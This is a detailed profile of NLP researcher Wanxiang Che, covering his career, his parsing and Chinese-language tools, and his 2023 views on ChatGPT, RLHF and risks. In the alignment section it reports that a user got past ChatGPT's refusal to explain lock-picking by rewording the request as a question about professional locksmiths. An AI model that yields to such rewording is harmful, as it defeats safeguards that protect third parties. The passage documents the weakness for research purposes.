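# Wanxiang Che: career, research and views on large language models

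## Education, posts and professional roles

Wanxiang Che (车万翔) is a professor of computer science at Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT), a university in north-east China, and a senior member of its Research Center for Social Computing and Information Retrieval (SCIR). He works on natural language processing (NLP), which builds software to analyse, understand and produce human language. He is closely associated with the Language Technology Platform (LTP), HIT's software for analysing Chinese text, which the university says more than 600 organisations have shared. He has held office in the Chinese, Asia-Pacific and international NLP societies, and in 2025 he was one of the four people who made the final decisions on papers for the field's main annual conference. In March 2023 he edited a report on what ChatGPT meant for NLP research, which included much of his own work.

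For most of Che's career, natural language processing (NLP) researchers built a separate program for each task, such as finding the boundaries between Chinese words, finding the grammatical relations between words, or translating. That changed with pre-trained language models, which are neural networks that first learn to predict text from a large amount of writing and are then adapted to particular tasks. A large language model (LLM) is a very large network of this kind, like the ones behind ChatGPT, and can perform many tasks from instructions in ordinary language.

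### Career at Harbin

Che earned both his degrees at the School of Computer Science and Technology of Harbin Institute of Technology (HIT), the bachelor's in July 2002 and the doctorate in December 2008, according to his HIT profile, *Wanxiang Che*. The profile lists his posts in reverse order, without dates. The earliest are internships at two corporate laboratories in China, Microsoft Research Asia and IBM China Research Lab. He then became a teaching assistant at HIT, and later an assistant professor. A third internship followed, at the Institute for Infocomm Research in Singapore. If the list is strictly chronological, he was on HIT's staff when he went there.

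He was then a visitor at Baidu, the Chinese search company, before HIT made him an associate professor. While in that post, he visited Stanford University's NLP group. After he returned, he became a doctoral advisor, a status separate from the professorship at Chinese universities, and then a full professor.

Che's visit to Stanford probably took place around 2012 or 2013. HIT-SCIR's publication list, *Wanxiang Che*, includes a paper he wrote with Mengqiu Wang and Christopher Manning of Stanford for the July 2013 conference of the AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. Co-authorship does not prove that he was in California at the time, but this is the only paper on the list that he wrote with Manning.

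The latest dated entry on his university profile is a tutorial from July 2021. The staff list of Harbin Institute of Technology's School of Artificial Intelligence gives his post as deputy dean of the university's Institute of Artificial Intelligence. That list mentions his role at a 2025 conference, so it cannot be much older than that. Both pages give natural language processing as a research interest, but the staff list replaces the older profile's "Artificial Intelligence" with large language models. He continues to publish on these models. His page in the ACL Anthology, the field's online archive of papers, lists a 2026 journal article, written with five others, on how to tell when a model benefits from examples placed in its instructions.

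### SCIR and its leaders

Language research at HIT is older than SCIR. Li Sheng, a former Communist Party secretary of the university, founded its Machine Translation Research Laboratory. At a ceremony the university described in *The Faculty of Computing held a event where "Language and Intelligence Shine"* (2025), colleagues gave him a plaque for the laboratory's fortieth anniversary, which puts its founding in the mid-1980s. Zhou Ming and Wang Haifeng were among the alumni who paid for a new student prize at the same event.

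Wang links that older laboratory to SCIR and Che. SCIR's directory, Harbin Institute of Technology's *成员信息* ("member information"), lists him as a visiting professor whose main job is vice president of Baidu, which Che visited and which holds a licence for LTP. Wang and Che also co-wrote a 2016 paper on parsing (working out the relations between the words of a sentence) and a 2020 paper on keeping a dialogue coherent. The copyright notice on SCIR's website starts in 2001, the year before Che finished his first degree.

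SCIR is small for its output. It had seven faculty members, four of them professors, at the end of 2021, when the university published *Research Center for Social Computing and Interactive Robotics* (2021). They worked on language analysis, information extraction, sentiment analysis, text generation, question answering, conversation systems and social prediction. The university credited the centre with about 500 papers "in recent years" and more than 100 finished or ongoing projects, funded by national research programmes, foreign partners and companies. The page's title uses a newer English name, "Social Computing and Interactive Robotics", which keeps the initials, but its text still uses the old name.

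Two colleagues hold posts senior to Che's. Ting Liu, who works on NLP and social computing, is a vice president of HIT and has co-authored many of Che's papers, from parsing work in 2016 to a 2023 collection of Chinese sentences with errors of meaning. Bing Qin directs SCIR, where Che's older profile lists him as vice director. She also chairs the Chinese Information Processing Society's committee on affective computing (software that deals with emotion) and has led a key project of the National Natural Science Foundation of China.

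Che belongs to SCIR's LA group. On his profile and in one version of the SCIR directory, *成员信息*, LA stands for "language analysis". In another version, apparently a later one, the group has the same initials but its subject has changed to 语言智能体, "language agents", which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. That version also combines the groups for decision intelligence and brain-inspired computing into one.

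### Offices in learned societies

Che holds his main office in China in the Chinese Information Processing Society (CIPS), as deputy director and secretary-general of its committee on computational linguistics. He also sits on the society's council. The *Proceedings of the 24th China National Conference on Computational Linguistics* (2025), from the society's flagship meeting, CCL, describes CIPS as the country's largest academic and industrial community in NLP. The meeting began in 1991 and concentrates on the languages of China. In 2025 it accepted 87 of 228 submissions, 60 of them in Chinese, with four reviewers for each submission. Che is the last of eleven authors on one of the English papers.

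Che served two terms as secretary of the Asia-Pacific chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (AACL). The parent association, the ACL, is the main international society for NLP. The chapter's members, who elect its board, chose him for 2021–2022 (AACL, *2021Q1 Reports*, 2021) and again for 2023–2024 (AACL, 2023). HIT's staff list still describes him as secretary, but it is out of date, since Thepchai Supnithi holds the post for 2025–2026, according to AACL's *2025Q3 Reports* (2025).

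The secretary handles the chapter's affairs and maintains its policies and procedures. As secretary, Che also sat on the five-member committee that coordinated the chapter's 2022 conference. The corresponding committee for 2026 chooses that conference's general chair and programme chairs, which gives some idea of the committee's influence.

Che's record of conference work is longer than his time on either board:

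- publication chair of EMNLP, another large NLP conference, in 2011, and of ACL in 2015
- faculty advisor to ACL's student research workshop in 2015 and 2018
- area chair at ACL, overseeing reviews in one part of the programme, in 2016
- sponsor chair of ACL in 2017 and 2018
- organiser of tasks for SemEval, a series of public contests in analysing meaning, in 2012 and 2016

### ACL 2025

Che's most powerful conference post was programme chair of the ACL's 2025 annual meeting in Vienna, which he shared with Joyce Nabende, Mohammad Taher Pilehvar and Ekaterina Shutova. The front matter of ACL's *The 63rd Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (2025) confirms the post and contains a message that all four signed, so the explanations and opinions in that message are shared. Roberto Navigli, the general chair, expected around 5,000 participants, more than at any earlier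 ACL meeting.

Authors first submitted their papers to ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system that runs in cycles through the year and serves several conferences. Every paper received at least three reviews and a meta-review, in which an area chair weighs the reviews against each other. Authors could then commit the reviewed paper to ACL. The 169 senior area chairs made recommendations on the committed papers, and the four programme chairs made the final decisions. The programme chairs also served as guest editors-in-chief of the February 2025 reviewing cycle, from which most of the papers came, and helped to recruit for that cycle, which needed 11,720 reviewers.

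The chairs counted 8,360 unique submissions across the December 2024 and February 2025 cycles. They accepted 1,699 papers (20.3%) for the main conference and 1,392 (16.7%) for Findings, a companion volume for sound papers that miss the main programme.

The chairs calculated those percentages from all submissions to the two reviewing cycles, as earlier conferences had done, including papers that authors never committed to ACL. Authors committed 5,501 papers by one count in the message and 5,356 by another. The main conference accepted about 31% of the larger count, and the main conference and Findings together accepted 56%. Authors who committed a paper after seeing its reviews therefore had much better odds than the headline rate suggests.

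The chairs said they chose 218 main-conference papers for oral presentation to cover a range of topics, not just those with the highest review scores. Twenty-five of those speakers also joined panel discussions, a new format that year, on five subjects, including the alignment of LLMs (making a model behave as people intend and in keeping with human values) and the interpretation of what happens inside models. Findings papers had their own poster session for the first time.

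The meeting's special theme was generalisation, or how well a model performs on data that differ from its training data. The four chairs wrote that people do this well and that models in real use should ideally match them. They acknowledged that LLMs had greatly improved generalisation, and invited papers on what still limits it in LLMs. Of 128 submissions on the theme, 41 were accepted to the main conference and 33 to Findings.

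### Honours

Harbin Institute of Technology gives the following prizes with their years. For the shared ones it adds Che's rank among the winners.

| Year | Honour | Che's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Qian Weichang Chinese Information Processing Science and Technology Award, first prize | Second |
| 2010 | Hanwang Youth Innovation Award | Individual award |
| 2012 | Heilongjiang Province Technology Invention Award, second prize | Second |
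| 2013 | AAAI Outstanding Paper, honourable mention | – |
| 2015 and 2016 | Google Focused Research Award | – |
| 2016 | Heilongjiang Province Science and Technology Progress Award, first prize | Second |
| 2020 | Heilongjiang Youth Science and Technology Award | – |

The three prizes with a rank look like team prizes for SCIR. The centre counts exactly one first prize for provincial scientific progress, one second prize for provincial invention and one Qian Weichang first prize among its own awards. They are good evidence of Che's standing in the laboratory but weaker evidence of his individual work. The Hanwang award went to him individually.

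He is also a "young scholar" in the Heilongjiang Scholar scheme, named after the province around Harbin, and a "national-level young talent", a title he shares with at least two colleagues on the staff list. Neither title is dated. His teams have also won first place in parsing contests.

### Teaching

Che's most widely recognised course is "Advanced Language Programming", an online introduction to programming in Python. It was named a National Excellent Online Open Course in 2017.

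His specialist teaching has mostly been through tutorials for other researchers and students, many of them at CIPS events. He taught at the society's first Advanced Technology Tutorial in August 2017, the nineteenth in 2019 and the twenty-third in 2021. In October 2019 he also gave students two talks about the profession, six days apart, the first on the core competency of an NLP researcher and the second on how to give a talk.

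The titles of his technical tutorials show what he thought worth teaching and when. In 2017 and 2018 they were about using deep learning (many-layered neural networks) to analyse words, grammar and meaning. One, at a conference in Taipei in November 2017, had six parts on lexical analysis and parsing alone. In December 2018 his subject was still "structured prediction", in which a program produces a whole structure, such as the tree of relations in a sentence, rather than a single label.

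By October 2019 the title had become "Pre-training Models: A New Paradigm for NLP". He used it again in December 2020, and in July 2021 he taught a summer school course on NLP as "A Pre-trained Model Approach". Che was thus telling students, three years before ChatGPT appeared, that the methods of his field had changed. He also continued his older work. His profile from the same period lists a research project on parsing meaning across languages and first place in a 2019 contest for systems that parse meaning.

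## Research on analysing the structure of language

Until about 2022, most of Che's research was based on the idea that a computer handles language better if it first works out the structure of a sentence: its words, its grammar and the relations of meaning between its parts. The case for this is especially strong in Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, so a program that looks for people or events in a text must first determine which characters belong together. Each later step can then build on the earlier ones. A program that has identified the verbs can more easily find their subjects and objects, and then work out who did what to whom.

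Programs learn these steps from hand-labelled sentences, which are scarce and expensive. It therefore makes sense for one laboratory to build good tools and share them for others to use as a starting point. Che, Zhenghua Li and Ting Liu described such a toolkit, LTP, in 2010.

### The Language Technology Platform

Che, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *N-LTP*, demonstrated a later version of the platform on the sentence 他叫汤姆去拿外衣, "He told Tom to get his coat". A conventional analysis of it goes like this:

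1. Word segmentation divides the characters into 他 (he), 叫 (told), 汤姆 (Tom), 去 (go), 拿 (get) and 外衣 (coat).
2. Part-of-speech tagging labels 他 as a pronoun, 汤姆 as a proper noun, 外衣 as a common noun and the other three words as verbs.
3. Named entity recognition marks 汤姆 as a person.
4. Dependency parsing attaches each word to the word it depends on, called its head. 他 is the subject of 叫, and 外衣 is the object of 拿. The main verb, 叫, has no head.
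5. Semantic analysis finds relations of meaning. Semantic role labelling takes each verb and identifies its participants, such as the person who gets something and the thing he gets. Semantic dependency parsing links pairs of words, and one word can have several links.

The last step produces a semantic graph, which can link 汤姆 to both verbs because Tom is both the person who is told and the person who is to get the coat. A grammatical dependency tree leaves out one of these links because it gives each word only one head.

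The original LTP was written in C++. N-LTP, the neural version, is a Python package built on ELECTRA, a pre-trained language model. ELECTRA turns each character into a list of numbers that reflects its context, and six small components, one for each task (semantic analysis counts as two), use those numbers to label the text. Earlier Chinese toolkits had a separate model for each task instead of a shared one.

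Sharing one model across tasks can make it perform worse on some of them, so Che and his co-authors first trained a separate "teacher" model for each task. The shared model then learned from the teachers' outputs as well as from the human labels. They also limited the influence of large datasets, so that a dataset 16 times the size of another supplied only 8 times as many training examples.

They compared N-LTP with Stanza, a multilingual toolkit that covers four of the six tasks. They used F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a system's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it finds).

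| Task | Stanza | N-LTP, separate models | N-LTP, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word segmentation | 92.40 | 98.55 | 99.18 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 98.10 | 98.35 | 98.69 |
| Named entity recognition | 89.50 | 95.41 | 95.97 |
| Dependency parsing | 84.98 | 90.12 | 90.19 |
| Semantic dependency parsing | – | 74.47 | 76.62 |
| Semantic role labelling | – | 79.23 | 79.49 |

Separate models already achieved most of the improvement over Stanza, so it probably came from the pre-trained model rather than from sharing. Sharing mattered more for speed and memory use. The shared version ran 4.3 times as fast as the separate models and used half as much memory as Stanza, although it did two more tasks.

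In a second comparison, against the best specialised system for each task, N-LTP scored higher on five tasks but lower on semantic dependency parsing (75.76 against 80.38). Che and colleagues attributed the lower score to the many task-specific techniques in the rival system. On that test, the shared model also scored slightly lower than N-LTP's separate model.

The Chinese internet companies Tencent and Baidu hold licences for LTP, according to Harbin Institute of Technology. The university counts organisations that have shared the platform, not active users.

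### Names in two languages

English had more hand-labelled data than Chinese. In 2013 Che published two papers with Mengqiu Wang and Christopher Manning of Stanford on using translations to make up some of the difference. Translations can help because a sentence and its translation often contain different clues about the same name.

In *Named Entity Recognition with Bilingual Constraints*, Che, Wang and colleagues gave the example of Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve. A program analysing Chinese text can easily miss his name because the character for "Ben", 本, is common in ordinary Chinese and rare in foreign names. The English word "Ben" strongly suggests a person. Chinese can also clarify English. In *Effective Bilingual Constraints for Semi-supervised Learning of Named Entity Recognizers*, Wang, Che and Manning pointed out that "Foreign Affairs" in an English sentence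 might mean a ministry or just a subject, while the Chinese 外交部 clearly means the ministry.

Both methods started with an existing program for each language, which estimated how likely each label was for each word. Another program aligned the words of the two sentences. The simplest rule required aligned words to have the same label. In the first paper, this rule raised the Chinese F1 score only from 69.45 to 69.82 and lowered the English score from 79.68 to 78.84. Some alignments were wrong, and the people who labelled the two languages had followed different standards. For example, they had marked "development zone" as a location in Chinese but not in English.

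Che and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a preference. For a Chinese label *c* and an English label *e*, its strength is:

λ(c, e) = P(c, e) / (P(c) × P(e))

The value λ is above 1 when the two labels occur together more often than they would by chance. The researchers estimated it from text that the two programs had labelled automatically, so nobody had to label translations by hand. Their method then chose the labels with the highest total score, which was the sum of the log probabilities of all the labels in both sentences and a weighted log λ for each aligned pair. The weight was the probability that the alignment was right, so doubtful alignments had little influence.

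The Chinese score rose to 75.02, mainly because the program found more of the names. The English score rose only to 80.10, and a simpler version had a gain of nearly the same size that was not statistically significant. The method was also slow, handling 1.5 sentences a second compared with 317 for the original program.

Most users do not have a translation available, so the team labelled 80,000 sentence pairs with the bilingual method and used the Chinese half to retrain an ordinary Chinese program. That program scored 72.77 without any English input, keeping more than half of the gain.

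The paper by Wang and colleagues used a different search method, based on random sampling, and favoured labelling a name consistently throughout a document. At first, penalties for inconsistency made the Chinese results worse, because a program could avoid a penalty by leaving a name unlabelled. Adding a reward for consistent labels fixed this. The full method removed 18.6% of the baseline's error in Chinese and 9.9% in English, where error is the gap between the F1 score and 100.

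AAAI gave this second paper, with Wang as first author, the honourable mention for "Outstanding Engineering Design" in 2013. Chinese national programmes and the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded both papers.

### Parsing competitions

Che's teams regularly entered shared tasks, which are public competitions where research teams run systems on the same data and are ranked by the same measure. The best known are those of CoNLL, a conference on language learning by computers. Harbin Institute of Technology lists these results:

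| Year | Competition | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | SemEval: English word meanings, using Chinese translations | First |
| 2008 | CoNLL: grammar and semantic relations in English | Second of 19 |
| 2009 | CoNLL: grammar and semantic relations in several languages | First of 21 |
| 2012 | SANCL: parsing web text | Third |
| 2016 | NLPTEA: diagnosing grammatical errors in Chinese | First |
| 2017 | CoNLL: parsing raw text in many languages | Fourth of 33 |
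| 2018 | CoNLL: parsing raw text in many languages | First of 27 |
| 2019 | CoNLL: parsing meaning in several notations | First of 16 |

For 2012 the university also lists Stanford's second place among his results, which suggests that he worked on that entry too.

The main measure in 2017 and 2018 was the labelled attachment score (LAS), the share of words to which a parser gives both the right head and the right type of relation. The sentence about Tom's coat has seven units, counting the full stop, so a parser that gets five of them right has an LAS of 5/7, or 71%.

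The competition gave teams raw text, so they could also lose marks by dividing it into words incorrectly. Zeman, Hajič and colleagues (2018) explained in *CoNLL 2018 Shared Task* that the score therefore combines precision and recall. If a system splits 外衣 (coat) into two words and gets everything else right, it produces eight units, six of them correct, against seven in the reference answer. Precision is 6/8 and recall is 6/7, so this one error lowers LAS from 100% to 80%.

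In 2017 Stanford won the contest with a score of 76.30 and the HIT team scored 72.11, according to the ranking by Universal Dependencies, the project whose grammatical scheme the contest used. The next year Che's team built on Stanford's parser. In *Towards Better UD Parsing*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2018) described three main changes to the parser and measured the effect of each on development data, which is set aside for such tests.

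The first change was to add contextual word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. Older systems gave "bank" the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money, whereas the new vectors, from a method called ELMo, depended on the rest of the sentence. The team trained an ELMo model for each language on 20 million words of unlabelled text. This raised LAS by an average of 0.84 points on the larger treebanks (collections of sentences with their correct analyses).

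The second was an ensemble of three parsers, which the team trained from different random starting points. Averaging their scores added 0.55 points. The entry would still have come first without the ensemble, with 75.26 instead of 75.84.

The third was to train on combined treebanks. The score for a small treebank of Norwegian dialect rose from 51.05 to 58.49 when the team added a larger Norwegian one, but the score for a small Galician treebank fell from 66.71 to 56.73 after similar treatment. Combining languages helped in only one of the four pairs they tried, Ukrainian with Russian. They used combinations only where tests showed a benefit.

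For some languages, better word segmentation improved results more than any of these. The team's own segmenter raised the development score for Chinese from 66.16 to 75.78 and for Vietnamese from 48.58 to 57.53. These gains are good evidence that later steps depend on earlier ones, and they show how much an early mistake can lower the score.

The final score of 75.84 was an average over 82 test sets in 57 languages. A Warsaw system that came third or fourth scored 73.02, according to the *Proceedings of the CoNLL 2018 Shared Task* (2018). The average includes some very poor results in languages with little or no training data. The HIT system scored 0.64 in Thai, where the best system reached 13.70, and 8.54 in Breton, where the best reached 38.64. It came sixth on a measure that included word forms and second on one that included dictionary forms, because the team used the organisers' baseline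 for both.

A good parsing score does not guarantee a more useful program. Zeman and colleagues made this point and arranged a separate test, in English only, of how well the parsers' output served applications such as opinion analysis. The main weakness in the case for explicit analysis is that the contests measured how accurately a system found structure, not whether anyone needed that structure.

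Much of the 2018 system came from earlier work by Che's co-authors. Jiang Guo had worked on transferring parsers between languages, Bo Zheng on using unlabelled text to improve word segmentation, and Yijia Liu on combining differently initialised networks. Zheng and Yijia Liu were also on the 2018 team, with Yuxuan Wang and Ting Liu. Yunlong Feng and Libo Qin shared equal credit with Che for N-LTP. The papers list affiliations but not supervisors, so they do not show which of these people were Che's students.

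### The turn to pre-trained models

ELMo was a pre-trained language model, so by 2018 Che's parsing already relied on the kind of system that would later compete with it. The following year he worked directly on such a model with Yiming Cui and other colleagues. *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT* (Cui, Che and colleagues, 2019) adapted Google's BERT. Cui, the first author, belonged to both SCIR and the Chinese speech technology company iFLYTEK.

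BERT learns by predicting masked, or hidden, pieces of text. The Chinese version works with single characters, which can make prediction too easy. For example, the original method might hide only the first character of 模型 (model), leaving the second as a strong hint. Whole word masking, which BERT's developers had introduced for English, hides both.

This requires finding the word boundaries in the training text, which Cui's team did with LTP. Only the training text needed segmentation. The finished model still read single characters, so people could use it in place of the original BERT without running LTP. *ChineseBERT* (2021), a later model that also used information about the shape and pronunciation of characters, relied on LTP in the same way.

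The gains were mostly small. Cui's team ran each experiment ten times, and the average F1 rose from 86.3 to 86.7 on questions about Wikipedia passages and from 41.3 to 43.9 on a harder set of questions. On legal documents, where they suspected that word segmentation was less accurate, it rose only from 74.3 to 74.4. Most other tasks improved by between 0.2 and 0.5 points. The largest model they released reached 57.5 on the harder questions, so size and other changes to training mattered far more than masking.

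Even the small gains are hard to attribute to masking alone, because the team started from Google's finished model and trained it for another 200,000 steps, which the original BERT did not receive. *Is Whole Word Masking Always Better for Chinese BERT?* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) made a more direct comparison of three models, one trained with masked characters, one with masked words and one with both. After further training on tasks that involved whole sentences, the three performed about equally well.

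## What he argued about ChatGPT, alignment and the future of his field

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It could translate, summarise and answer questions in Chinese without a separate program for each task, and the text did not have to be divided into words first. In *ChatGPT 调研报告* ("ChatGPT research report"), Che, Yang and colleagues (2023) assessed what this meant for their field. HIT's NLP institute dated the report 6 March 2023 and marked it for internal reference, but it circulated online.

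Che edited the whole report. He wrote the first chapter, on ChatGPT's background, strengths and risks, with Muyun Yang and five others, and the last, on the future of NLP, with Ming Liu. Colleagues wrote the five chapters in between. Later in 2023, Che was first author, with 22 co-authors, on an article in the journal *Scientia Sinica Informationis* titled, in translation, "Natural language processing in the era of large models: challenges, opportunities and development".

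### A new way to store knowledge

In chapter 1, Che and his six co-authors asked what scientific problem ChatGPT had solved. Their answer was that it gave people a new way to store knowledge and call it up, after databases and search engines. They compared the three like this:

| Where the knowledge is | Precision of storage | How people call it up | Naturalness of the request |
|---|---|---|---|
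| Relational database | High | SQL, a formal query language | Low |
| Internet | Medium | Keywords | Medium |
| Large model | Low | Ordinary language | High |

A railway database, for example, gives an exact departure time to anyone who can write the query. A large model accepts the question in any wording, but its knowledge is spread across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so there is no single entry to look up or correct.

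The chapter includes tests from 24 February 2023 that illustrate this. One question was whether Lu Xun and Zhou Shuren were the same person. Lu Xun was Zhou's pen name, but ChatGPT answered that they were two people, although it also gave Lu Xun's real name as Zhou Shuren. It repeated the mistake when the user disagreed. It also said that the 2022 World Cup, which had ended in December, had not yet taken place.

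The comparison works well for factual questions but less well for translation or programming, where the user wants a task done. It also makes the three methods look more separate than they are. Che and his co-authors expected search engines to supply chatbots with evidence and recent facts, and Microsoft was already combining the two.

### Whether parsing still needs its own research

In chapter 7 of the report, Che and Ming Liu wrote that large models already contain the information that word segmentation, part-of-speech tagging and parsing provide. They concluded that these tasks no longer needed dedicated research. Che had spent most of his career on such tasks, and his team had won an international parsing contest less than five years earlier.

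The argument depends on what the tasks were for. Most users want a translation or an answer, and parse trees were supposed to help programs produce these. If a model can do so without a tree, better trees have much less practical value, even if the model would make mistakes when asked to draw one.

The linguist Yulin Yuan (2024) described how a model might do this. *ChatGPT 等大模型的语言处理机制及其理论蕴涵* ("The language processing mechanisms of ChatGPT and other large models and their theoretical implications") explains the two main components of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. The attention mechanism weighs how relevant other words are to the current one and brings in information from them. A feed-forward network then processes the result. Yuan argued that the model uses these components to track grammatical and semantic relations between words, which helps it predict the next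 word. His account makes Che and Ming Liu's claim plausible, but it does not measure how much of a sentence's structure a model recovers.

Dianbo Sui and Cuiyun Gao, who wrote chapter 6, asked three chatbots to divide 用毒毒毒蛇毒蛇会被毒毒死吗 into words. The sentence means roughly "If you poison a venomous snake with poison, will the poison kill it?" The character 毒 can be the noun "poison", the verb "to poison" or part of 毒蛇, "venomous snake". ChatGPT twice joined the noun and the verb into a single word, 毒毒. Perplexity AI changed the sentence before dividing it, and YouChat answered the question instead of dividing it. Sui and Gao concluded that no system could yet segment the sentence correctly.

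The trick sentence shows that a model can be fluent in Chinese and still fail to give a correct analysis on request, though one such sentence is little evidence of how it handles ordinary text. The failure matters to anyone who needs the analysis itself, such as a linguist or a dictionary maker. The example also suggests that linguistic knowledge is still useful, because writing a test like this requires knowing where Chinese word boundaries are hard to find.

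Chapter 1, which Che also co-wrote, adds a more practical qualification. With enough labelled data, a small model trained for a traditional task such as sequence labelling, which includes word segmentation, might still be the better choice because it would be cheaper to run and possibly more accurate. The two chapters are compatible, since a tool can remain useful after research on it has stopped being worthwhile, but the conclusion in chapter 7 sounds more final than the evidence in chapter 1 supports.

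Che's later publications are less categorical. The *Scientia Sinica* article was more hopeful about the field, and its title gives opportunities and challenges equal weight. *Large Language Models Meet NLP* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, May 2024), a survey with Che as corresponding author, still treated it as an open question whether LLMs had solved the traditional tasks.

### Universities and industry

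Che and Ming Liu had two other worries about their profession. One was that ChatGPT had removed the boundaries between tasks by treating them all as turning one text into another. A researcher who specialised in a single task could therefore have little left to study. Chapter 1 gives an example from translation. More than 96% of the instructions used to train InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, were in English, and none were in Serbian, yet ChatGPT translated Serbian correctly. Its pre-training data probably included Serbian text, but a small model trained for particular language pairs could not have done the same.

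They also worried that companies had the computing power, the users and their feedback. They called this an "AI Matthew effect", after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have plenty. Che and his chapter 1 co-authors cited an estimate that training GPT-3, a 2020 model, once would take 355 years on a single graphics processor and cost $4.6 million.

Many researchers elsewhere were similarly shocked. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers and reported that the explosive growth of LLMs had surprised many people in the field, even though the field had helped invent them.

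Che and Ming Liu responded with a list of open problems. Some concerned improving ChatGPT, such as by making its answers reliable and reducing its need for labelled data. They noted that a model restricted to established facts would lose much of its creativity, and suggested letting users choose between reliability and creativity. Others were to explain how such models worked, evaluate them automatically, run them cheaply and adapt them to fields such as medicine and finance.

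Academic NLP researchers still have work to do, and the 2025 ACL meeting that Che helped to run attracted thousands of papers. But this does not settle the worry about industry, because companies could build all the leading systems even as the field produces more papers. Chapter 1 expressed the hope that open-source sharing would prevent a monopoly. Chinese companies have since released strong models whose parameters anyone can download, so universities can study and adapt them. Training a leading model from scratch is still far beyond most academic budgets.

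### Perception, a body and social life

Che and Ming Liu expected NLP to keep moving towards larger models, more text and one design for every task. They did not think this would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's. People also learn language through hearing, sight and touch, and connect words with what they perceive.

To explain what was missing, they used a scheme by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, who had divided the sources of information for language learning into five "world scopes":

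1. small collections of text
2. text from the web
3. sight and hearing
4. action in the physical world, through a body
5. interaction with human society

Che and Ming Liu thought ChatGPT's underlying model belonged to the second scope, but that conversation with users had taken ChatGPT straight to the fifth, though it still lacked the third and fourth. They expected AGI to arrive "in the near future" once a version could handle images and sound and control a body, but they gave no date.

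Their view of ChatGPT's social abilities was generous, given that they complained elsewhere in the same chapter that it behaved identically with every user and did not store or use personal information. They also gave no test for the understanding that a model without senses would lack. Progress on the third scope came quickly. OpenAI announced GPT-4, which could take images as input, eight days after the date on the report.

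### Learning from human preferences

Alignment, in the report, mostly means getting a model to give the answers that people want. Che and his chapter 1 co-authors adopted OpenAI's three aims, that answers should be truthful, harmless and helpful. The main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Weinan Zhang and five colleagues explained in chapter 2. It works like this:

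1. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the language model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. People compare the answers in pairs and mark the better one.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts those choices.
4. The language model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

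In step 3, the difference between two scores determines the predicted choice. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of answers A and B, the usual formula is:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points for A gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

Step 4 needs a safeguard because the reward model only approximates human judgement. A language model trained only to raise its score could drift towards strange answers that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grew as the model's word choices diverged from those of the starting model. It also mixed in some of the original text-prediction training so that the model would not get worse at standard NLP tasks.

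Che and his chapter 1 co-authors thought RLHF had reduced harmful and biased output, but they were inconsistent about how much. They wrote "to some extent" when discussing ChatGPT's strengths and "greatly" when discussing its weaknesses, and gave no measurements for either claim. They also showed that a user could easily get around ChatGPT's refusals by rewording a question. When asked how to pick a lock, ChatGPT refused, saying that lock-picking was illegal, and recommended a locksmith. When asked how a professional locksmith picks a lock, it gave six-step instructions.

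They also saw a problem in the method itself, because a model trained on people's choices partly reflects their preferences, and an unrepresentative group can introduce new biases. OpenAI had used a team of about 40 people for InstructGPT. Raters also tended to prefer longer answers, which looked more complete, and Che and his co-authors gave this as the reason ChatGPT was often long-winded. In chapter 4, Yongdong Xu and two colleagues added that a rater's mood could affect the rankings.

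Chapter 1 mentions one alternative, from the AI company Anthropic, in which a model, instead of people, judges which answers are harmless. This saves labour, but the model's standard of harmlessness still has to come from somewhere, so the question of whose preferences count remains.

### Risks and the law

Che and his six co-authors listed seven risks:

- misuse, such as cheating in exams or writing fake news
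- false information, which is especially dangerous in medicine and law
- leaks of private information, including facts a model works out for itself
- psychological harm to users, including dependence on a chatbot
- harmful speech, such as racism and sexism
- disputes over intellectual property
- monopoly by the few companies that can afford to train large models

They discussed technical remedies for some of these and found them weak. OpenAI's tool for recognising AI-written text, for example, caught only 26% of it. DetectGPT, a Stanford method, needed no training data but required access to a model's word probabilities, which many companies did not provide.

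In chapter 7, Che and Ming Liu concluded that technology could deal with some of the risks but that more of them required law and other means. This is reasonable for copyright and monopoly, which are already partly legal questions. Che and Liu did not say which of the other risks technology could deal with, or propose any particular law.

The list omits loss of human control, in which a capable AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend and people cannot stop it. This is a notable gap, given the report's expectation that AGI would arrive before long. A Peking University-led survey of alignment research, also from 2023, did cover the risk of human extinction.

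The gap in the list is weak evidence of what Che himself thought, because seven people wrote the list and introduced it as a selection of important risks. Other Chinese researchers also concentrated on harm to society. *The Social Opportunities and Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, by Huimin Chen, Zhiyuan Liu and Maosong Sun of Tsinghua University, covers information pollution, social power, ethics and law, and ideological security.

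Che's circle also treated safety as a research subject. The *Scientia Sinica* article covers safety, fairness and explainability. Xuebo Liu and colleagues (2023) at HIT's Shenzhen campus, two of whom also worked on that article, counted alignment with human preferences as one of five main areas of research on large models, and safety and controllability as another.

### Arithmetic and logic

Che and Ming Liu wrote that ChatGPT could not do even slightly complex arithmetic or logical reasoning, and they blamed the "natural limitations" of generative language models. Such a model produces text piece by piece according to what is likely to come next, without applying the rules of arithmetic, so a wrong number can look almost as likely as the right one. They favoured connecting the model to other software. Meta's Toolformer, for example, could call a calculator, and other systems wrote and ran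 short programs.

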